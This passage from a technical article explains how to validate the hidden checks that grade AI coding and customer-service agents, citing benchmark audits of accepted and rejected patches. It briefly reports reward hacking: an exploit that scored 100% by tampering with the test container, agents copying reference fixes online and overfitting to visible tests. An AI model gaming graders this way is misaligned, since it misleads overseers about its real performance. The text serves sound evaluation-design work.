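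Publishing such a score at least shows readers how much of a result could come from doing nothing. The requirement for a complex state is harder to meet. If the correct final state is the same as the starting state, an agent that does nothing will pass however complex that state is, so the task's author has to change the task or check something besides the database.

One solution is to require the agent to record a proper refusal. If the policy tells the agent to document each refused refund in a ticket, the golden state contains that ticket and an idle agent fails. Thinkingbox's reviewers require every task's checks to reject an agent that does nothing. In the missing package case, for example, the customer asks only for information, but the policy requires a change to the ticket.

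If a refusal should leave no record, the grader can check what the agent tells the customer. An agent that refuses every request would also pass this check, so the author should pair the task with a similar one in which the request is allowed. In the order service, one customer could ask to cancel a shipped order, which a written policy forbids, and another could ask to cancel an open order. An agent that always refuses or always cancels would fail one of the two tasks.

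There is little evidence that later versions of τ-bench solved the problem. Sierra, the company that maintains it, says it has incorporated many community fixes into the airline, retail and telecom tasks, but it is unclear whether these fixes lowered the score of a do-nothing agent. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which uses the airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, still describes the scoring as a comparison of the final database plus any required communication. Under that rule, a do-nothing agent would pass a refusal task that requires no particular message.

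The golden state can also equal the starting state when a task requires the agent to write to the database. *Beyond Approved Actions* counts 206 tasks in another benchmark, STATE-Bench, that involve writing to a database. In nine of them, the writes cancel out, so a comparison at the end can't show whether the agent made them.

*Think Before You Act* also uses the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares the state and the response after every user turn. These more frequent comparisons could detect a change in one turn that a later turn reverses. They work because the user's messages are fixed in advance. In a free conversation, two correct agents may make the same change at different points, so the task's author would have to check the history of writes instead.

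## Testing the checks before they grade an agent

A bug in a hidden check affects every agent it grades. In Sion and April's study, the script that ran the tests called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed them crashed on every version of the services, including the correct reference. The script recorded each crash as a failure, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed to be wrong. *VerifierBench* reports the reverse problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

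An author can find such mistakes by running the checks on versions of the system that are clearly right or clearly wrong.

### The procedure in order

1. Run the checks on the unrepaired system. At least one must fail.
2. Run them on the reference fix. All must pass.
3. Run them on several correct fixes that different people or models wrote independently. All must pass.
4. Run them on plausible wrong fixes. Each must fail at least one check.
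5. Repeat all these runs from fresh data. The verdicts must not change.

The author should work out each expected verdict from the task statement before running anything, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, the task authors label alternative and defective submissions in advance, and a second annotator reviews the labels without relying on the grader's output. If a label and a verdict disagree, either could be wrong. *Veritas* has a person decide every such case instead of simply dropping the submission.

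In the first step, the reported fault must cause the failure. If the order service fails because another program is using its port, the result looks right but doesn't show that the check detects the fault, so the author should read the failure message.

When the agent's job is to operate a system, an agent that does nothing is the equivalent of the unrepaired system. *Veritas* tested such an agent on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and in 23 of those the official grader gave the agent full marks. τ²-bench therefore still has the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found in the original τ-bench.

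The second step tests the environment as well as the checks. *Veritas* tried 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. The reference solution failed the task's own tests in 22 and produced no verdict in 10 more, and one environment did not build. *Veritas* excluded all 33 and did not count them as faults in the tests. If it had kept them, a correct agent would probably have failed them too.

### The order service as a matrix

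For the order service, the author can make a table with a column for each version and a row for each check. In every check except the visible test, the grader starts with 20 units, places order A and sometimes order B, and cancels A twice. It runs the condition of the `CHECK` constraint as a query because installing the constraint would change the service.

| Check | Unrepaired (should fail) | R1 (should pass) | R2 (should pass) | W (should fail) | Decision |
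|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible test | passes | passes | passes | passes | keep as a regression test |
| `stock <= received`, A and B | passes | passes | passes | passes | drop |
| Conservation, A only | fails | passes | passes | passes | change: add order B |
| Conservation, A and B | fails | passes | passes | fails | keep |
| Second reply must be 409 | fails | passes | fails | fails | drop, or add to the task statement |

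The 409 check fails the two wrong versions and passes the reference fix, so without the R2 column it would look as good as the conservation check with both orders. Only a second correct fix shows that it is too strict.

The conservation query can stay as it is, but the seeded data need order B to expose W.

The condition `stock <= received` accepts all four versions, and the author can safely drop it because the conservation query catches every violation it would catch. If stock plus open orders equals `received` and no order has a negative quantity, stock cannot exceed `received`.

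The visible test also accepts all four versions, but it is still needed to catch another wrong fix, N, which rejects every cancellation with a 409. N passes both the conservation check and the 409 check, but it fails the visible test, which requires the first cancellation to return the units. A check that accepts every version in a matrix may be useless, or the matrix may lack the wrong fix that the check is meant to catch.

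To look for such gaps, the author can delete one check at a time and rerun all the versions. Without the conservation check, W passes. If deleting a check changes no verdict, the check is redundant or the author needs another wrong fix. *Veritas* requires this deletion test for its τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, and *VerifierBench* similarly alters one check in each grader.

### Seeded faults and the detection rate

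A seeded fault is a mistake someone deliberately puts into a correct version of a system. The detection rate is the share of seeded faults that at least one check catches. Checks that reject the reference fix don't count, since otherwise a grader that rejected everything would score 100%.

Four seeded faults for the order service could be:

| Fault | Check that detects it |
|---|---|
| W caps the stock at `received` | conservation, with A cancelled twice and B open |
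| N refuses every cancellation | visible test |
| L ignores a repeat only if it concerns the last order cancelled | conservation, after cancelling A, then B, then A again |
| X also cancels the customer's order C | permitted-changes list |

The conservation check with A cancelled twice detects one of the four faults (25%). Adding the visible test raises the rate to 50%, the longer sequence to 75%, and the permitted-changes list to 100%. The 100% means only that the checks detect every fault on this list. An author who forgot about L would also have reported 100%, even without the longer sequence.

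Sion and April compared tests from different sources by seeding faults in three services. They wrote one service themselves, with 14 faults. Two models not otherwise involved in the study wrote the others, a room-booking service with 17 faults and an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault is one local edit to the correct version. One model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, built each service from the specification and wrote its own tests. Verifiers that had not seen its conversation then wrote separate tests.

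| Source of the tests | Faults detected | Tests that wrongly fail the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model in a fresh conversation, from the specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| The same, from the specification and the code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| The same, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

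The difference between 85.1% and 95.4% comes from a few faults. The verifier did better on 11, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. On the loan service, the builder and all three versions of the same-model verifier detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. GPT-5.5's lower result doesn't show that a second company's model is useless, because the study compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this work.

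If a program has to pass every test, even a few wrong tests can block a correct one. After the researchers corrected their test script, the tests with the highest detection rate still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Removing every test that failed on the reference reduced this to 2 runs. In both, a test required the service to accept passwords with characters that cannot be encoded. The specification neither requires nor forbids this, but the reference accepts such passwords, so running the tests on it could not expose the mistake. Running them on a second correct service that rejected such passwords would have.

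These faults cannot show how well the hidden tests detect errors, because every planted fault had to fail a hidden test to be included. The hidden tests therefore detect 100% of them by construction. Anyone evaluating their own hidden checks has to write the faults without looking at the checks, or ask somebody else to write them.

Tools can generate many faults automatically, but a person has to review those that pass the checks. *Veritas* cut short or corrupted Terminal-Bench reference solutions to make 133 altered versions, and the official tests accepted 44. On inspection, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a command that printed a message. The other 10 were wrong. If all the rejected versions were also wrong, the tests missed about one wrong version in ten, not the one in three suggested by the raw count of 44 out of 133.

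An alternative that takes less work is to write one deliberately bad fix that passes every visible test but ignores the requirement the task is about, then confirm that the hidden checks reject it. Veit used bad candidates for the projects in *Good Tech, Messy Spec*, and W serves the same purpose here.

Che and colleagues combine this with more specific faults. For each of their game tasks, the checks must reject a naive solution with common logic errors, as well as versions that each lack one required capability. Each of these versions must fail a scenario designed to test the capability it lacks. The checks must also accept two correct solutions that work differently, and the main one must stay well inside every numerical tolerance. In a comparison, checks built without the missing-capability versions let some wrong agent submissions through.

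### How much a run of passes proves

If the checks would fail a fraction p of the correct fixes that agents might write, then n independent correct fixes all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n do pass, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this probability falls to 5%.

| Correct fixes tried, all passing | 95% upper bound on false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
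| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

A grader that passes thirty correct fixes out of thirty could therefore still reject nearly one correct fix in ten. Few authors will have as many as thirty, and the three correct fixes for the order service (R1, R2 and R3) would leave the bound at 63%. In *EngiWorld*, the grader accepted all five alternative designs for one group of tasks, which is reassuring but on its own leaves a bound of 45%.

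The formula assumes that the fixes are a random sample of what agents will submit. Thirty variations on R1 that all return 409 would pass the 409 check but provide no information about R2. With only a few fixes, it is better to pick ones that differ wherever the task statement leaves a choice, such as the reply, the stored columns or the order of the writes. The bound no longer applies to fixes chosen this way, but they are more likely to expose an unfair check.

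Besides the grader that overlooked a default value, *VerifierBench* includes another grader whose author tested it only on examples that shared its mistake. For a banking task, a model listed the tools that a correct agent could use but left out a harmless query that the task permits, and the correct example it wrote for testing didn't use the query either. The test on that example failed because the model had used up its allowance of test runs, but the model submitted the grader anyway. The grader rejected all nine valid solutions in the benchmark's hidden set.

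### Checks that change their verdict

A check is unstable, or flaky, if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Even rare instability matters when a fix has to pass every check. If each of 100 independent checks wrongly fails a correct fix in 0.1% of runs, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Three runs would probably miss this, since there is a 74% chance that all three pass. About 30 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spurious failure. *Veritas* ran 140 SWE-bench tasks three times and excluded two whose verdicts changed. A similar three-run filter in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) removed 6.8% of the tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Both filters probably kept some tasks whose verdicts change only rarely.

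Model judges can be unstable too. *Veritas* ran the judge used in the benchmark MCP-Atlas on the same inputs twice, with the judge's randomness setting at zero, and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

Most unstable checks have ordinary causes:

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | a test fails when it runs across midnight | start the clock at the same time in every run |
| Ordering | the database returns rows in a different order | sort before comparing, unless the contract fixes an order |
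| Leftover data | an earlier test has already cancelled order A | load a fresh database for each test, and also run the tests in reverse |
| Ports | the previous service still occupies port 8080 | ask the operating system for a free port |
| Startup and background work | the first request arrives before the service is ready | repeat a harmless request until it succeeds, with a time limit |
| Network and packages | a download fails or installs a newer version | fix the versions and serve packages from a local copy |
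| Computing resources | a busy machine exceeds a two-second limit | reserve processor time and memory, and allow generous limits |

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) also lists network availability, computing resources and package version selection as reasons results change. Model-written checks need particular attention to random values and files. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found nondeterministic calls in 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones, and risky file access in 4.4% and 3.5%, respectively. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tests the starting data separately by building each environment twice from scratch and comparing the two.

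Rerunning a failed test until it passes is a poor remedy because the fix may be faulty. If R1 doesn't lock the order, two simultaneous cancellations will occasionally add the units twice. A grader that requires only one pass in three attempts would nearly always accept this version. When repeated runs give different verdicts, the author should first repeat the test on a fix that handles simultaneous requests correctly. If that fix also fails sometimes, the check or its environment is unstable.

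### Keeping the grader away from the agent

Even an accurate check is useless if the agent can change it or read its answers. *Veritas* cites an exploit that solved no tasks yet scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted whatever output came back. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* requires the agent to be completely isolated from the correct answers.

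For the order service, the grader can work like this:

1. Stop the agent and copy only the files that the task allowed it to change.
2. Build the service from those files in a new container, with a freshly loaded database.
3. Start the grader in a second container that holds the checks and the golden data, and send requests over HTTP.
4. Query the database through a separate account, and store the verdict where the service cannot write.

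When the agent's job is to operate the system, the final database is its answer, so the grader cannot reload the seeded data. The grader should copy the database after the agent stops and run the checks on the copy.

Che and colleagues run their checks on a copy of the agent's files, in a separate container without network access. They also block outside access while the agent works. Keeping the tests secret doesn't help much if the agent can find the reference fix online, and in trials with an open network, some agents copied code from the public projects that the tasks came from.

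### Replaying reference solutions in Boundary-Bench

A grader that has passed all these tests can start rejecting correct work when its environment changes. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used a system they call Boundary-Bench to run 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under increasingly strict security settings. The strictest setting allows connections only to listed websites, makes the system directories read-only and removes administrator rights.

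The researchers first replayed every task's reference solution under the strictest setting. Fifty passed unchanged, and for another 32 tasks they wrote new solutions that obeyed the restrictions. The remaining seven were impossible, for instance because the task required installing a program in a directory that was now read-only. Without the replay, those seven would have looked like agent failures.

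Next, the researchers reviewed runs in which the agent had reached the stated goal but failed the tests. These came from five tasks whose tests required an incidental detail. One task was to build the database program SQLite in a specified folder. Agents did this, but the test checked for the program only in the administrator's search path.

Davidovich and colleagues changed the tests only to accept an additional location, leaving the task instructions and every substantive assertion as they were. They applied the same repaired test at every security level and kept the original verdicts for comparison. Under the strictest setting, the pass rate on the SQLite task rose from 0% to 80.6% of 36 runs, and on one other task it rose from 0% to 19.4%. Pass rates on the remaining three tasks didn't change.

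One of those three required a statistical program. Nearly all the agents' estimates were correct, but every test that opened a new session failed because each agent had installed the program so that only its own script could find it. A grader that rebuilds the order service in a fresh container could reject a fix for the same reason, so the task statement should specify which files the grader copies and how it starts the service.

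Broadening a test can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail, so this rule cannot correct a test that accepts wrong work. The review didn't look for such tests. After broadening any test, including a published one, the author should run the wrong fixes again. If the order service's reply check accepts any status below 500 instead of only 409, R2 passes it, but so do the unrepaired service and W. The conservation check then has to reject both the unrepaired service and W.

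### Checks that models write from the task alone

Language models now write many graders, often without a reference fix. *Veritas* tested how well this works by giving GLM-5.2 only the task and its starting environment, then comparing its graders' verdicts with those of the official graders. The researchers first tested the official graders with a procedure much like the one above and excluded verdicts they found wrong.

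They measured agreement with Cohen's κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as an error.

| Benchmark | Best of seven general coding agents | *Veritas* |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.69 | 0.72 |
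| Terminal-Bench | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

*Veritas*'s lead is uncertain, because most configurations ran only once and two runs of one competing agent on τ²-bench differed by 0.08. Its weak results on the last two benchmarks are clearer. On Terminal-Bench, its graders rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

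*VerifierBench* found the same tendency in 19 models. Their graders rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 95% of invalid solutions and accepting 67% of valid ones. In detailed records for nine of the models, graders that rejected every solution they tested caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections. An author who has a reference fix can catch any such grader by running it once on that fix.

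*Veritas* tries to reduce false rejections by telling the model to use the loosest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones. For example, a grader should check an error's type, not its exact message. When the researchers removed this rule and the eight other writing rules, κ on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, as the graders made more assertions and rejected more correct attempts.

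A comparison can also become too loose. One Terminal-Bench task gives the agent protein sequences and asks which positions have an unnamed feature. In the training examples, the feature occurs only at the amino acid cysteine. Two general coding agents wrote graders that required an exact answer they had guessed incorrectly, so the graders rejected the reference solution. With the same models, *Veritas* produced graders that checked little more than the format and whether every listed position was a cysteine. These graders gave the right verdict on all seven test submissions, but they would also accept a wrong selection of cysteines. No test submission contained this error, because every wrong submission had a missing or damaged answer file.

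## How often loose checks accept wrong fixes

Planted faults test a grader only against mistakes that somebody thought of, and agents make others. To count those, several research teams ran further tests on patches (the code changes that agents submit) that a benchmark had already accepted. For SWE-bench Verified, their estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong range from about 8% to 20%. The estimates differ partly because the teams used different criteria for calling a patch wrong.

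### Required and incidental behaviour

*TestJack* describes the problem with three sets of behaviours. B(T₀) is what the benchmark's tests check, B(P) is what the task statement P requires, and B(G) is what the reference fix G does. In a well-formed task,

B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

The tests check only part of what the task requires, so a fix that passes them is guaranteed to be correct only within B(T₀) and can still be wrong elsewhere in B(P). The reference fix does everything required, but it also makes incidental choices that the task statement leaves open.

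Suppose the order service's grader ran only the visible test, with R1 as the reference fix:

| Behaviour | Tests check it | Task requires it | R1 does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A as the only order, one cancellation returns its units | yes | yes | yes |
| With B open, cancelling A again changes nothing | no | yes | yes |
| The second cancellation gets a 409 | no | no | yes |

A witness test demonstrates an error in the second row. It checks something the task requires, and the reference fix passes it while the fix being examined fails. For example, a test that cancels A twice with B open and expects a stock of 15 is a witness against W. A test that expects a 409 reply also separates R1 from another fix, R2, but it isn't evidence against R2 because the task doesn't require that reply.

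This method can't find errors in an agent's fix that the reference fix also contains. Suppose the task statement covers simultaneous cancellations, but the reference fix, R1, doesn't lock the order. A test of that requirement would fail on R1, so the audit would discard the test and miss the same fault in an agent's fix.

### TestJack's audit of accepted fixes

For each accepted fix, an agent running GPT-5.5 sets up three copies of the project: one with the fix, one with the reference fix and one with neither. The third shows which of the benchmark's tests pass without a fix. The agent divides the task statement into requirements and notes which ones the tests cover. It then looks for suspicious places in the fix, such as new code that no benchmark test runs, and writes a test for each suspected violation.

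A test qualifies only if the reference fix passes it and the agent's fix fails it. A second agent then compares the test with the task statement, without using the reference fix to infer requirements, and rejects it if it checks for anything the task didn't require. The agent's fix counts as refuted if at least one test remains.

| Benchmark | Accepted fixes | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
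| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

Counting the refuted fixes as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. This drop depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the accepted fixes. Without it, the share of refuted fixes is 18.6%. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old projects. SWE-Marathon's rate is higher still, but it comes from only two tasks.

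One refuted fix came from a SWE-bench Pro task on the music server Navidrome. The task was to store the paths of each album's image files, and the task statement required a new database column. The agent added the field to the program but didn't write the migration, the script that creates the column. The benchmark ran one test, which scanned a folder and didn't use the database. The witness test applied the project's migrations to a temporary database and checked for the column. The project's storage tests also failed on this fix, but the benchmark didn't run them.

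In another task, the fix had to count conflicting records, but the agent's version always reported a count of one. The benchmark's test contained a single conflict, so the wrong program gave the right answer. Testing the conservation rule with order A alone has the same weakness. *TestJack* draws no conclusion about the agent's intent, partly because the example in the task statement mentioned one failure.

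Requirements that the statement only implies are harder to judge. If more than half of the evaluated models usually skip an implied requirement, *TestJack* treats the requirement as ambiguous and the statement as at fault. In one DeepSWE task, a text display had to report whether it was "following the end", and the statement allowed two readings when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 fixes followed a different reading from the reference, so none counted as wrong on that basis. The rule can err, since models may share a misreading or omit something they identify as necessary.

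A cheaper version of the audit examines up to three fixes per task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at about 15% of the cost. But it rejected 1,863 of 2,931 accepted fixes, and the full audit rejected only 49.2% of those. *TestJack* attributes the disagreement mainly to ambiguous statements. The full audit has a limited search budget, so some of the extra rejections could be right. Still, a test that fairly exposes one wrong fix may reject another fix for a reason that nobody has reviewed.

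### UTBoost

Earlier studies had examined the same question for SWE-bench. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then ran them on the reference fixes and on accepted patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

Researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. One task required the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test had values missing from both x and y, so it accepted a patch that crashed when only x had a missing value.

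On the tasks with inadequate tests, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 previously accepted patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%). These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmarks because they exclude patches for every task whose tests seemed adequate.

The published total of 345 wrong patches also includes some that were accepted because test results were misread. SWE-bench's log parser sometimes read a description as the name of a test and missed the real name. Fixing the parser exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught.

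The human review makes these findings stronger evidence than differences from the reference alone. But the findings probably undercount wrong patches, because one fairly old model wrote the tests and the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed.

### PatchDiff

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 accepted patches that three tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Their paper, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, provides the most direct evidence on whether a patch that differs from the reference fix is necessarily wrong.

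The researchers first ran each project's complete test suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed with the original fix, so a patch can pass while breaking something that another file covers. The complete suites showed that 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the reference fix passed. To exclude unstable tests, they repeated those tests 20 times on the reference, and they ignored failures that concerned only coding style. The remaining failures are strong evidence that the patches are wrong, and finding them required no new tests.

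Next they used PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand:

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

One wrong patch was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary. The patch disabled the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, so SymPy accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. In two of the correct cases, the reference fix contained a change unrelated to the issue.

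A difference therefore proved an error in fewer than three in ten cases. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are certainly wrong, which would inflate the tools' reported success rates by about six percentage points. If every uncertain patch were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

### SWE-ABS

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without basing them on agents' submissions. GPT-5 first writes tests for the code that each reference fix affects. The system then generates variants of the fix that still pass the original tests, and three language models vote on whether each variant behaves the same as the reference. The system adds a test to reject any variant that is judged different but passes the new tests, and it relaxes any test that fails a variant judged equivalent.

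The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank.

The top five agents were only 2.4 percentage points apart at the start, so even small changes in score could change their ranks. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected 105 of the same patches, about 1%, and changed 24 ranks.

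Some of the added tests initially enforced details of the reference fix. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53 and corrected them. The figure of 2,184 includes rejections by the corrected tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces it to 1,683, or 15.2% of the accepted patches, and reduces the number of rank changes to 25. Those 53 tasks are about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, so the total depends heavily on whether the corrections were sufficient.

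The main example in *SWE-ABS* is questionable. The task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The reference fix converts the password to text, and an added test uses a password that isn't text. That test rejected 25 patches that had passed the original tests. But the issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. The test is fair only if something else available to the agent, such as Django's documentation or existing code, shows that the framework accepts them.

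The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. These counts suggest which kinds of errors the tests catch. They are weaker evidence that the patches are wrong, because every reported category is a type of error and none covers correct patches that the tests rejected.

### Comparing the estimates

| Method on SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches | Share rejected or judged wrong |
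|---|---|---|
| Complete developer test suites | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff with manual inspection | 877 | about 11% (estimate) |
| *SWE-ABS*, leaving out the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| *SWE-ABS*, with corrected tests | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| *TestJack* | 805 | 7.6% |

The patches came from different agents, and all of *TestJack*'s came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Together, the figures suggest that roughly one accepted patch in ten is wrong, possibly more. The checks in other benchmarks can be much looser. *TestJack* refuted 29% of accepted fixes on SWE-bench Pro, and the tests added in *BACKENDFORGE* cut GPT-5.5's successes from 31 tasks to 16.

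All these methods rely on a single reference fix. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used several solutions instead. They audited submissions that had passed the official tests on AtCoder, a programming contest site. A coding agent wrote difficult inputs after seeing only the problem statement and one solution. Eight accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output, and a separate program rejected any input that the problem statement didn't allow.

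The audit confirmed errors in 589 of 20,375 accepted programs (2.9%). The researchers had withdrawn another 125 findings because a wider vote among accepted programs favored the flagged program over the eight solutions. Of those 125, 123 came from a single problem. If eight independent solutions can agree on a wrong answer, a disagreement with one reference fix should at least be checked.

Invalid inputs can also give false evidence that a program is wrong. When Xie and colleagues applied the same checks to tests from five agents, they dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem statements ruled out. In the order service, an order for minus two units would be such an input unless the task statement or documentation specified how to handle it. The 2.9% rate is weak evidence about repairs, because contest problems define their inputs and outputs far more exactly than most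 bug reports do.

### The gap between visible and hidden scores

Hidden tests accept some wrong fixes, but visible tests can be much worse. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues define the gap for a program c as

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests. The tasks have an average of 59 visible tests of single features and 93 hidden tests of combined ones. A reference program passes both suites for every task, so a high visible score doesn't rule out a high hidden one.

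Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests under three search procedures, but its scores on the hidden tests were about 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, although even the strongest had one.

Agents probably fit their programs to the visible tests. The hidden tests add no requirements, yet models with almost identical visible scores differ widely on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores persisted as agents continued their search, and in several settings it grew. One would expect this if agents kept repairing the visible failures but didn't work on the connections between features.

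A gap can also arise without any fitting. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that combines five features passes only 77% of the time, compared with 95% for a test of one. This effect shrinks as the features become more reliable. At 99%, the combined test passes about 95% of the time, so accumulated small errors can't explain a gap of more than 40 points when visible scores are nearly perfect.

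A better alternative explanation is that combining features is harder. Features that work alone may need a common design before they can share data, and a single fault in that design can make many hidden tests fail. To distinguish this from fitting to the visible tests, one could give some agents the same specification without those tests. If they did as well as the other agents on the hidden tests, difficulty would be the more likely cause. If they did better, the visible tests probably misdirected the other agents.

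### What correct behaviour leaves out

A behavioural check can be sound and still accept work that a maintainer would send back. If an agent copied R1's status check into several places and wrote no tests for it, the order service's replies and database rows would all still be correct.

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It couldn't see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and it passed them 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Reviewers then examined 15 submissions, each from a different task, and judged that the project could merge none of them without substantial further work.

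Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests anyway. The other four had these problems:

| Problem | Submissions that passed the tests (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Core functionality wrong or missing | 1 |
| Too few tests | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 |

Only the first row is a false acceptance, because the other problems don't make the program behave wrongly. METR estimated that the four submissions needed an average of 26 minutes more work, and at least 15 each. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each original task, so the agents had done much of the work, but passing didn't mean they had finished it.

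Four passing submissions are too few to support a general rate. By the formula used earlier for false rejections, finding that none of the four was ready to merge is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. The agent used a basic setup and a model from early 2025, so the result doesn't measure what current agents can do.

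Better agents may write better documentation, but a behavioural grader would not detect the improvement, because documentation and readable code don't change an HTTP reply or a database row. A task that requires them needs a separate review of the submitted files.

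## How often strict checks reject correct fixes

It is harder to show that a check is too strict than that it is too loose, which takes only one wrong fix that passes. A rejected fix may really be wrong, so someone first has to decide whether it does what the task statement asks. Most statements are informal prose, which is why most of the early evidence on false rejections came from engineers who read tests one task at a time.

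In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to prepare SWE-bench Verified. According to *Veritas*, they flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this or other problems and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The screening missed many unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

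| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details that the statement leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the statement doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its companion tool pyreverse draws class diagrams, and the issue is a request for the diagrams to show the types written in the code. The hidden test file imports `get_annotation`, a function that the developers added in their fix but that the issue never mentions. An agent that gets the diagrams right without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test checks a diagram.

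A SymPy task has the second flaw. SymPy's developers fixed three reported problems with one mathematical function in a single pull request. The task statement describes only one, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample, which consisted of tasks that o3 often failed. Unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing a task, so they will be unusually common in such a sample. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. That is a minimum if the engineers were right about each one, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

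### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and the agent receives written requirements and an interface description along with the issue. OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

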